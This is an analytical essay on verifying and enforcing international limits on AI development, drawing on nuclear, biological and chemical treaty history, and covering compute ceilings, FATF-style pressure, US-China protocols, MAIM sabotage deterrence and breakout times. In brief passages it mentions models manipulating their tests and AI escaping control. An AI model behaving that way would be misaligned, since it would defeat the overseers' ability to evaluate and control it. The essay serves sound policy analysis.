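Syria's case took much longer to settle. Israel bombed the reactor in 2007, and President Assad's government denied any secret nuclear work and obstructed the investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Inspectors got full access only after his overthrow in late 2024. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reported that the IAEA's head has now said the reactor was nearly complete and could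 have produced material for weapons. Nineteen years after the air strike, inspectors found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, at a site that the new government disclosed, according to a second Al-Monitor report (2026).

North Korea is the only one of the four that got the bomb. In 1992, inspectors found that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. Baker thinks a 1994 deal with the United States probably slowed the programme for some years. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors' finding, so better detection would not have changed the outcome.

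### A private supplier with state customers

Libya tried to buy uranium centrifuges because it could not build them itself. Khan, who had developed Pakistan's uranium enrichment, first offered to sell it centrifuges in 1984, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). Libyan officials turned him down because they thought the technology was too demanding for their country. They later returned to Khan, and in 1997 they received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. By 2000 they had successfully tested one. They then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type. Khan's network arranged the order through suppliers and intermediaries in 13 countries, but the rotating parts never arrived.

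The network also gave Libya documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign that anyone there had worked on them and concluded that Libya lacked the ability to make the components. The weapons programme had produced almost nothing in twenty years, despite a large budget. *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* (Hart and Kile, 2005) quotes a description of the country's weapons laboratories as "weak, inefficient and demoralized".

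Libya's head of intelligence reportedly offered to give up the country's weapons programmes in March 2003. That October, Italian authorities seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Tripoli, and the Bush administration said the seizure helped persuade Libya. The seizure can't have started the talks, which had begun seven months earlier, and other observers give more weight to years of economic sanctions. The search also missed another container of parts on the same ship, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya*.

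The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* reports that experts had long suspected Khan but could not confirm their suspicions until the seizure. His laboratory had government support and printed colour brochures for its customers, which makes him hard to classify as a state or private actor, much like the middlemen who sell AI chips to buyers with links to the Chinese military. In the nuclear cases, private actors mattered because they helped governments. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* found no evidence that terrorist groups had benefited from the trade.

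### Biological and chemical weapons

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention even though it was one of the treaty's three official custodians. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Soviet Biopreparat programme employed more than 50,000 people and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. American officials suspected a violation after anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. But Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody the power to inspect. The scale of the programme became clear only when two of its senior scientists defected.

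The same government behaved much better under its missile treaties with the United States. Baker finds that it mostly complied with them, and that the treaties with thorough inspections led to only one accusation of serious secret cheating, over a missile Russia developed in breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States made the accusation about five years after development began. Five years later, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles.

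This is the best evidence that verification affects whether a great power cheats. It isn't conclusive, because missiles are easier to see than laboratories and the early treaties set limits that the Soviet Union could easily accept. A ceiling on AI training would require states to give up more than those limits did.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy, but it kept using chemical weapons. Sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, while Russia protected it in the Security Council.

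Aum Shinrikyo had more money and talent than almost any other violent group. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets that may have approached $1 billion. Its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. It built a plant to produce sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly. The sarin it did make killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and injured thousands.

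The cult broke no treaty, because treaties bind governments and the Chemical Weapons Convention had not yet come into force. Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until after the subway attack. Such a law would have given police grounds to act much earlier.

### What is missing from the record

Baker cites a count of seven states that covertly pursued nuclear weapons while ordinary NPT members: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. None of them acquired a bomb while still a member. The four nuclear powers outside the treaty are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, and North Korea, which violated it openly.

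A count of cheating by treaty members leaves out India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined and so got the weapon without breaking the treaty. The success of states outside the treaty doesn't prove that leaving or staying out is the better strategy. A government determined to build a bomb had good reason not to sign, so the holdouts may have succeeded because they were more determined.

The record also omits any programme that nobody discovered. Baker gives two reasons to think few countries have secretly built nuclear weapons. Governments want others to know they have them, for deterrence and prestige, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors did. The first reason is weaker for biological weapons, which the Soviet Union did not want to publicise. It may be weaker still for AI, since a government with a secret superintelligence project would gain little by announcing it before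 it had a decisive lead.

The known cases suggest that secret weapons programmes stay hidden for a long time. Iraq's lasted about ten years before it was exposed, Libya's 20, Syria's reactor about five, and the Soviet programme 16, until the first of the two defections. Four exposures in about 51 years of secret work is roughly 8% a year, far below the 30% used earlier as an illustration for AI projects. At 8%, a project has about a 66% chance of staying hidden for five years. The true rate could be lower, because the calculation leaves out programmes that were never discovered. But these governments faced weak inspections or none, so a well-verified AI treaty might expose violations sooner.

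The Soviet case also gives little reason to expect whistleblowers to expose a secret project. If Biopreparat had an average of 25,000 staff over those 16 years, one of them exposed it in about 400,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 1,000 insiders would face a yearly exposure risk of only 0.25%, compared with 63% in the earlier illustration. Many of the staff presumably didn't know what their work was for, and Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad. AI engineers with foreign contacts might be more willing to talk, but a treaty shouldn't depend on their doing so.

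### Were the leaky bans worth having?

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. Of the roughly 185 states that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, only North Korea has since built them.

The treaty is only one reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, so they had less need for their own, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their nuclear work. Bombs are also expensive, and many governments had no enemy that would justify the cost. Kennedy's figure probably reflected how many countries would soon be able to build a bomb more than how many wanted one. Nobody knows how much of the gap between 20 and nine the treaty explains.

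The evaders' decisions are better evidence that the rules had some effect. Iraqi officials told inspectors they had rejected one enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the supplies would have attracted attention. Libya had to rely on a black market that delivered incomplete machines. Secrecy made both programmes slower and less efficient, even though nobody reliably detected them.

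After the discovery of Iraq's programme showed that the rules had failed, the IAEA offered governments a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location where they suspect undeclared work. As of 2023, Baker knew of no state that had built or run a secret plant for nuclear fuel or bomb material while under such an agreement. Iran did some undeclared nuclear work under one, but inspectors detected it. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since few states that wanted a bomb had accepted the stronger inspections.

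The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to defend on these grounds. It failed to stop the largest known programme and still has no inspection system. The United States rejected a proposed system in 2001. One American ambassador said a violator could still have hidden significant work at undeclared sites, while some accounts attribute the rejection to concern for commercial secrets.

The Soviet biological weapons programme did no known harm to the treaty members that complied. Cheating gained the Soviet Union little, because biological weapons did not let it overpower rivals that had nuclear weapons. But a country that secretly built superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so a violation on the same scale could do far more damage to an AI treaty than it did to the ban on biological weapons.

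### Chips as the new plutonium

Baker examines whether nuclear inspection could be a model for AI treaties and is cautiously optimistic. Like plutonium and enriched uranium, advanced AI chips are scarce, hard to make and possible to count. Few companies can make them, so their supply chain is even easier to monitor than uranium's.

Verification may also be politically feasible. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, and later let inspectors count warheads under soft covers that hid the design. The IAEA spent only about $150 million on verification in 2022. Baker estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about the same or less, though he wrote before companies bought most of the AI chips now in use. He adds two conditions: researchers must develop affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets, and governments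 should start early with a limited system they can strengthen later.

Inspectors have less to measure in AI than in nuclear work, which leaves physical traces. Samples taken in Syria in 2024 contained uranium particles 17 years after the bombing, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has processed bank payments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on all sides can check, while AI has no accepted test that reveals a harmful capability before it causes harm. This is a reason to limit training compute rather than capability, because inspectors can at least estimate compute from chips and electricity.

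The amount that inspectors must not miss is also much less stable for AI than for nuclear weapons. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. Some critics think the true figure is several times smaller, but physics keeps it constant. On the assumptions used earlier, about 290 H100s, or roughly one in 70,000 of the world's chips, could reach the Scher draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, about 30 would be enough for the same capability two years later. One advantage for inspectors is that chips wear out within years, while plutonium lasts for millennia.

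AI also has far more civilian users than nuclear power had operators to inspect. The world has only a few hundred nuclear power reactors, which IAEA inspectors can visit regularly, but more than a billion people use AI. Someone could hide a forbidden job among the enormous number of legitimate ones that each large data centre runs. An overly strict rule would also cost the economy far more than it did for nuclear power, so governments would face more pressure to weaken it.

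Countries might not get the chance to fix an AI treaty after it fails, as they did with the NPT. The NPT came into force in 1970, its main weakness was discovered in Iraq in 1991, and the Additional Protocol followed in 1997. Even then, each country had to accept the protocol separately, and many still haven't. Inspectors had time to recover because Iraq's progress was slow, but they would not have enough time if a secret AI project was two years from superintelligence when someone noticed the gap.

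### Why models are different

Finished models are much less like nuclear material than chips are, because anyone with a copy can make another for free. The nearest precedent is the weapon design that Khan's network sold. The IAEA was disturbed to find that much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, which made it easier to spread. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, warned that other countries or even al-Qaeda could have received copies of the design, according to Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?*.

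Libya had a leaked nuclear bomb design but couldn't use it because it lacked the nuclear material and the skilled people. A stolen or published AI model runs on chips sold for ordinary purposes and supplies some of the expertise itself. Controls on nuclear material can therefore make up for a leaked bomb design, but controls on chips could do the same for a leaked model only if they covered almost every advanced chip.

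The history of weapons bans is a better guide to limits on training AI models than to limits on access to them. Training a frontier model takes resources on the scale of the Iraqi or Soviet weapons programmes, and only governments and a few large companies have them. Using one takes much less. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and years to work, and fell short mainly because its members weren't good enough at the science. A similar group with access to an expert model might not fail in the same way.

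## Acting against private groups, small states and great powers that break the rules

A government can arrest members of a private group on its own territory, and a coalition of great powers can cut off a small state that refuses to join an agreement, but nobody can police a great power. Its rivals can only try to make sure it loses more by cheating than it gains.

### Private groups and the governments they live under

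Every company, gang or terrorist cell operates on some government's territory, and international rules usually reach it through that government. The main model is *Resolution 1540*, which the UN Security Council passed in 2004, a few months after Khan's network came to light. It forbids states to support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to outlaw these efforts and any help or financing for them, to keep track of dangerous materials, and to control their borders and exports.

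The Council acted under the chapter of the UN Charter that makes its decisions binding, so the duties applied even to states that had never signed a weapons treaty. A similar resolution on AI could bind holdout states in the same way, unless one of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States, China and Russia, vetoed it.

The duties would transfer easily to chips, which a government can count, guard and stop at the border, but badly to models. Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* argues that the resolution takes no account of intangible AI technologies with both civilian and military uses. Punzi's *New technologies and AI* (2024) also considers how military AI challenges the resolution, which originally focused on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

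By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report on their measures to comply with Resolution 1540, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). In 2004, the Council had asked for those reports within six months. A report shows that a country has a law but not that its police enforce it, and the committee that oversees the resolution can do little to find out. Three of its nine expert posts were vacant. Russia wants the experts to work under the committee's strict direction, while the United States complains that one Council member's opposition has kept them from attending regional meetings.

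The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created to set standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, puts more pressure on governments. It evaluates each country's rules and how well they work, then checks for improvement over the next three years. It has no legal power to force countries to change, but, as Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) explain, it publicly lists those with serious failings, which can then lose foreign investment, access to financial markets and the banking relationships they need to move money abroad.

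*Do Warnings Change Behavior* describes FATF's grey list as covering countries that have promised to work with FATF on their problems. Its other list, commonly called the blacklist, covers high-risk countries. A government can get off the grey list by fixing its failings. FATF (2026) removed Algeria and Namibia in June after successful on-site visits.

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose a similar system for civilian AI. An international body would certify countries whose rules met a common standard, and other states could refuse to export AI hardware to countries without certification. According to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a country could fail because its rules were too lax or because it didn't enforce them. A government that ignored a dangerous group on its territory would risk its whole economy's chip supply. This gives it a much stronger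 motive to act than a reporting duty does.

Wagman (2026), who once chaired FATF's risk group, thinks finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that is already global. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, she suggests that governments first agree on the risks they all want to avoid. Panels of public and private experts would then judge companies and states by results, since technical rules would be obsolete within months. Those that complied would gain trust and market access, and those that didn't would face rising costs. She thinks a US-China understanding is essential but not sufficient, and looks to a broader coalition such as the G20 to apply pressure.

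The FATF approach suits cumulative harms such as fraud better than pandemics, which a single lax country could be enough to cause. Banks can limit further harm at any point by cutting off a blacklisted country, but doing so would not recall a dangerous AI model that a company there had already published.

### What a US-China protocol could contain

The protocol that Bessent announced in May was a response to official alarm about one model, Anthropic's Mythos. TechCentral reported that government officials feared criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt markets and the global financial system. The US Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to make sure they fixed their vulnerabilities.

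The least controversial terms would be two promises modelled on Resolution 1540. Each government would make it a crime to use AI for mass-casualty weapons or attacks on banks and power grids, and would police its own territory. Each government could also require its developers to verify the identity of heavy users and to tell the other side's developers about accounts they had banned, so that a criminal who lost access to Claude couldn't simply move to a Chinese model.

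Incident reporting is another candidate. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* proposes that companies report critical incidents within about 72 hours. These would include the theft of a model's parameters, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, and failures of biological safeguards. Nobody can make a thief return every copy of a stolen model, so a report is useful because it warns banks, hospitals and other likely targets. A warning within three days could matter a great deal if the thief needed a few weeks to start using the model.

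Some experts would avoid negotiating commitments at all. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that neither government would make its safety measures conditional on the other's, but they would regularly share their assessments of specific risks and their methods for reducing them. This requires very little trust because neither side makes a promise it could break. For the same reason, neither would have grounds to complain if the other did nothing about a criminal group.

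Open-weight models are the biggest gap, because criminals can use them without passing an identity check. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a red line against publishing models with the most dangerous capabilities. The United States and China would have to test each model before release and block publication of any that crossed the line. Both governments value open-weight models too much to accept a broad rule, but one covering only models that help with biological weapons would affect few releases and cost their companies little.

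Hacking would be much harder to include, although it was the reason for the alarm about Mythos. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that many dangerous uses of AI also have military or intelligence value, such as finding unknown software flaws or persuading people to become spies. Both governments would like to deny these abilities to criminals while keeping them for themselves. A rule against publishing strong hacking models might suit them, since their own agencies could still use the models in secret. But neither government would let the other check what those agencies had.

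The protocol would also have to deal with groups that a state shelters or uses. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That clearly excludes an employee of an intelligence service. It covers a gang that officials tolerate because it attacks only foreigners, but those same officials would have to arrest the gang. Anthropic attributed the attempted break-ins of September 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and a protocol against non-state actors would not oblige Beijing to stop its own operations.

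Governments could narrow this gap by accepting a duty to respond to each other's evidence. If Washington gave Beijing evidence about a group in China, or the other way round, the host would have to act within a fixed time or explain why it hadn't. One refusal would prove nothing, because the evidence might be poor or the group hard to find. But if the host repeatedly refused to act against the same group, it would be reasonable to treat the group's attacks as the state's own.

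### Can Beijing police its own companies?

Several treaty designs assume that host governments enforce rules the way American or European ones are supposed to. For example, *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. National regulators with a high degree of political independence would license smaller models, and could shut down training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies.

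A regulator like this would be out of place in China, where agencies answer to the Communist Party and tend to enforce rules in campaigns when the leadership prioritizes an issue. Officials could press a regulator to overlook a large training run at a company they considered important to the country. Other countries would then learn very little from the regulator's signature on a safety report.

Local officials are another weak point because they benefit from growth and investment, and so have reason to protect an AI company that brings both. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A provincial government could shield a data centre in the same way, and China might then violate an AI treaty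 without its leaders intending to.

China's civil nuclear industry offers a better model for an AI treaty. Its regulators belong to Party-led ministries, but they are technically competent and work alongside IAEA inspectors. An AI treaty could similarly require competent regulators and access for foreign inspectors rather than independence, which China's system doesn't provide. It could also require the central government to do the inspections, bypassing local officials. But enforcement would then depend even more on a few national leaders, whose interests may change. For example, as China learns to make its own advanced chips, it will have less to lose from a cutoff of foreign supply.

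These are good reasons to change treaty designs, but they don't show that China would cheat more than the United States. The Megaspeed case suggests that politics may affect American enforcement too. Beijing can also act quickly against its companies' wishes, as it did when it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20. A treaty that relied on what foreign inspectors could count would be less exposed to the weaknesses of both systems.

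### Small states that stay outside

Scher and colleagues argue that a US-China coalition worried enough about superintelligence would have the influence to either bring other potential developers into an agreement or suppress their projects. MIRI points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on the US, China or both for trade and technology. A country that fell out with both would have few places to buy chips or sell its products, whereas during the Cold War a country that fell out with Washington could turn to Moscow.

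The coalition would start by making membership attractive. Members could use its computing clusters for approved work, and richer members would help poorer ones with technical advice and costs. This help matters because monitoring for violations is expensive and small countries have little intelligence capacity of their own. If the United States and China did most of the monitoring in the early years, others could join more cheaply later.

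Countries that stayed out of the coalition would lose access to chips, chipmaking machines and the coalition's data centres, which they might otherwise use remotely. MIRI also proposes that members ban imports of AI services from these countries. Otherwise, companies there could undercut companies in member countries that had to pay for safety and monitoring, and those companies would lobby their own governments to leave.

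Researchers are harder to contain than chips because they can move. The draft treaty therefore bars members' citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise helping with banned research anywhere in the world, and researchers who did so abroad would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, so a holdout would have to offer them more money to recruit them.

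If these measures failed, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, then to seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases it could destroy a project.

Time favours the coalition only if a holdout's chips, which it can't replace, wear out faster than algorithms improve. Suppose a fifth of the chips fail each year, while the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of what it was. The holdout's effective compute would then grow 2.4-fold a year. It would shrink only if efficiency gains dropped below 1.25-fold a year, far lower than any published estimate. Cutting off chips without limiting research would therefore slow a holdout but not stop it, so the rules about researchers are at least as important as the export controls.

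MIRI concedes several risks beyond reckless countries going ahead while careful ones slow down. A member could secretly move its research to a country outside the agreement. If other states discovered a holdout's project but weren't sure they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and start racing themselves. Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to predict how well their enforcement measures would work.

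The precedents are mixed. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how the world deals with countries that break the rules. But North Korea built its bomb despite the sanctions, and now that it has one, other countries are much more reluctant to attack. A great power can also weaken enforcement by protecting another state, as Russia did when it shielded Syria in the Security Council.

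If the US and China formed a coalition, rule-breaking states would lose their two most useful protectors, though Russia might stay outside it. Russia and North Korea both have nuclear weapons, so the last steps of the escalation plan would be extremely dangerous against either. The coalition would have to rely on denying them chips, and fortunately neither seems to have many. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, will soon have enough computing power to matter, but its largest site depends on an American customer and American chips, so Washington has a lot of influence over it without threatening force.

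### A pact that doesn't need trust

Excluding each other from the world economy would hurt the United States and China more than excluding a small holdout would. In September 2026, Wagman proposed a pact for two countries that will never trust each other. They would only have to agree on a few catastrophes that both want to avoid, such as losing control of systems that can copy themselves or help cause a biological attack. They could still disagree about censorship, surveillance and how fast AI should develop.

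The two governments would choose warning signs in advance. These could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual growth in chip use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards, each country would slow or pause specified kinds of development before anyone reached it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She aims to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the rational choice.

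Dong Ting, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, takes a similar view in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, asking whether trust should rest on unproven goodwill or on mechanisms that make deception harder and riskier. Scientists from both countries and elsewhere could decide which capabilities to test and how to check them without exposing a model's parameters. The agreement between Dong and Wagman is encouraging, though it doesn't show that the two governments agree.

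The proposal leaves open who decides that a warning sign has appeared, and the two governments were already arguing over a much smaller version of this question when they set up their incident channel. It also leaves the penalty for cheating unclear. FATF's methods work best on countries that need the world's banks more than the banks need them. After Russia invaded Ukraine, FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but put it on neither list that year. Sanctions on the United States or China would do far more damage to those who imposed them, and a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might accept almost any economic loss.

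### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI. They argue that great powers will deter each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. A state has reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project because the rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone is in danger if it loses control.

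Intelligence agencies first use spies and hackers to find out which AI projects a rival has, where they are and how far along they are. Each state also warns its rivals that it will disrupt any attempt to gain dominance through AI. If one of them tries anyway, the others start with covert sabotage. An insider or hacker might interfere with training so that the finished model performs badly and its developers don't know why. The precedent usually cited is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

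If covert sabotage isn't enough, the attackers escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, then to physical strikes, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. Ideally nobody would attack, because every government would know that a race for superintelligence would end in sabotage.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but sabotage has to succeed before the rival's project does. Suppose a racing state would gain W if its project succeeded and lose L if sabotage stopped it. Racing has a negative expected payoff only if the chance that sabotage will stop the project is above W/(W + L). That threshold is 50% if the loss is as large as the gain, but 91% if the loss is a tenth as large.

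A state can rebuild a damaged data centre, so it would lose little from limited sabotage compared with what it would gain from lasting dominance. The threat of limited sabotage will therefore deter it only if the sabotage is almost certain to work. The threat of a much more destructive attack would deter even if the attack were less likely to succeed, but such an attack would also be more likely to start a war.

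Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which a threat of war leads to an agreement. An American company, working with the government, develops AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China, afraid of what will come next, threatens war unless development slows. The two governments then agree to let China verify that American progress is slow. The inspections are mostly one-sided because China has few chips to inspect. China might also receive older models or a share of the economic gains. In this scenario, deterrence supports verification by giving the stronger side a reason to accept it.

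### Would the threat work?

A government needs to know what will provoke an attack, but AI progress has no obvious threshold. A missile launch is easy to recognise, whereas a company moves towards superintelligence through ordinary training runs and experiments. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as already existing. Yet AI already does a growing share of research at the leading American companies, and China's public response in 2026 was to hold summits. Perhaps China doesn't believe that superintelligence is close, or has decided that this isn't the moment to act. Either way, American companies can't tell how much further they can go before provoking an attack.

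Hendrycks and colleagues reply that governments should make the steps of escalation clear to one another and distinguish dangerous projects from normal uses of AI. Inspections could reassure rivals that a data centre was doing acceptable work. Wagman's warning signs could also serve as red lines, since a sudden increase in automated AI research is easier to recognise than superintelligence itself. But rivals would need inside information to measure that increase, so clear red lines would require the same verification as an agreement.

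Sabotage would also be harder if a state spread its project over a hundred small sites, because an attacker would have to find them. Even openly operated data centres are numerous. The Colossus 2 data centre has only about 7% as much computing power as the five largest American owners had in total at the end of 2025, so destroying it would delay American AI development without stopping it. A strike on the hardware would also leave the researchers alive and their algorithms intact, and a copy of a finished model's parameters could survive elsewhere.

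The best reply is that a hidden and scattered project would have a small share of the world's chips and would progress slowly, at least if the legal projects kept advancing. Attackers could also target its people, software or supply of new chips. These measures are more likely to delay a project than to end it. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a way to discourage an open race in huge data centres than as a defence against a covert project during a long halt, when delay might not be enough.

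The most serious objection to sabotage is that it could start a war. The American government could easily treat the destruction of a $36 billion data centre as an act of war, and might retaliate even for a cyberattack if it cut off a city's electricity as well as the data centre's. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want it to be widely understood that each side is ready to use sabotage, so that the victim of a limited attack wouldn't mistake it for the start of a larger one.

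These precautions would help, but they also make attacks more tempting by making them less risky. Suppose an attack on an American project would halve the chance that the United States later destroyed the Chinese state's independence, but carried a 10% risk of nuclear war. If China's leaders considered the two outcomes equally bad, they should attack only if they thought the chance of losing independence without an attack was above 20%. If remote sites and clear signals cut the risk of war to 5%, that threshold would drop to 10%. The lower risk makes China's threat to attack more believable, but it also makes China more likely to carry it out.

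### Demonstrating restraint

The United States could instead try to reduce China's fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how it could promise not to use any power it gained from AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling". They argue that governments should compare restraint with other strategies, but don't claim it is the best one. They also note that experts disagree sharply about how likely a preventive attack is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who consider it most likely.

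China would have to believe three things before it attacked: that such overwhelming power is possible, that the United States is about to get it, and that the United States would use it to trample China. If its leaders put these chances at 50%, 60% and 90%, the combined chance is 27%, above the 20% threshold in the first example. If American reassurance lowered the last figure to 50%, the combined chance would fall to 15% and an attack would no longer make sense. The promise wouldn't have to be fully convincing, and it wouldn't have to last forever because China might expect to catch up.

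Making the promise believable is difficult for two reasons. The first is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that seems large today, such as losing a reputation for honesty, could be trivial compared with what a dominant United States would gain by breaking its word. An aggressive government could therefore make the same promise as a peaceful one and wait until it was dominant to break it. The second is the type shift problem, which is that governments change. China might trust the current president but not the next one, or might expect any leader to become more aggressive after gaining so much power.

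Public promises would do little to solve either problem. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Patell and Guest therefore also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, using hardware to prevent AIs from having certain capabilities, and changing the rules on who in government may use powerful AI. The most reassuring measures would make trampling nearly impossible, but some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Patell and Guest find that a credible promise would be hard to make, even with great effort, if China were certain that the United States would soon have overwhelming power.

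Restraint also has a limit when the danger is loss of control, because a promise about how the United States would use superintelligence would not reassure a country that expects the AI to escape American control. That country would still have a reason to attack, and only slower or safer development would remove that reason. Reassurance can therefore supplement limits on training, but it is a poor substitute for them if China shares the fears behind the draft treaty.

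### Open violations and breakout time

An open violator can expel the inspectors, announce that it is leaving the agreement and use every chip it has. Its breakout time, the time it needs to reach the forbidden capability, then matters most. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a country needs to make enough material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year. An agreement is safer if breakout takes longer than the other parties need to notice the violation, decide what to do and act.

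Under the Scher draft, the parties would keep their existing chips in monitored facilities. The table shows how quickly three stocks of chips could resume large-scale training. It uses the same assumptions as before and also assumes that all the chips could work together.

| Stock of chips | Time to reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling | Time to match Grok 4 | Compute after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest American owners, 15 million H100e | 3 minutes | 23 hours | About 100 times Grok 4 |
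| China, 1.9 million H100e | 22 minutes | 8 days | 13 times Grok 4 |
| First stage of Stargate UAE, 250,000 H100e | 3 hours | 58 days | 1.7 times Grok 4 |

These times are optimistic, especially for the United States, because the chips are in many places and some are abroad. Building superintelligence would also take more than matching Grok 4, and could require years of research. Still, a violator could pass any likely ceiling on training compute before its rivals had time to respond. The real breakout time is the months or years of research it would then need, and nobody knows how long that would take. It would get shorter during a halt if researchers kept finding better algorithms in secret.

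MIRI's version of the treaty gives a withdrawing state 12 months to help disable its clusters. After that, the other states could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence. A state might cooperate if it left because it was worried about costs, but would not if it left to win a race. If the United States or China left to win a race, the others would again have to rely on threats of sabotage.

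Dismantling the chips and factories would lengthen breakout time the most. Plan A proposes the less drastic step of putting new computing power where the other side can reach it. If China broke the agreement, for example, the United States could disable much of China's new computing power before China had used it for long, and China could do the same if the United States broke it. This would make sabotage much more reliable, so the threat of losing some chips could be enough to deter a violation.

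Putting data centres within the other side's reach works best while the world is building them quickly. In the AI 2040 scenario, the world has about ten times as much AI computing power at the start of 2029 as it actually had in mid-2026. If all the growth went to sites within the other side's reach, those sites would hold 90% of the total, and a violator would be left with the older 10%. Under a strict halt, much less would be built, so the parties would have to move existing chips to get the same protection.

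Governments would dislike leaving their most valuable computers exposed. The United States would put more at risk than China because it has far more chips, and either side might worry that the other would invent a violation as an excuse to attack. A state planning to break the agreement could also destroy its rival's exposed data centres first and race ahead with its own. This plan would fail only if the rival could still hit back, so each side would need to keep its means of sabotage well away from the data centres and safe from a surprise attack.
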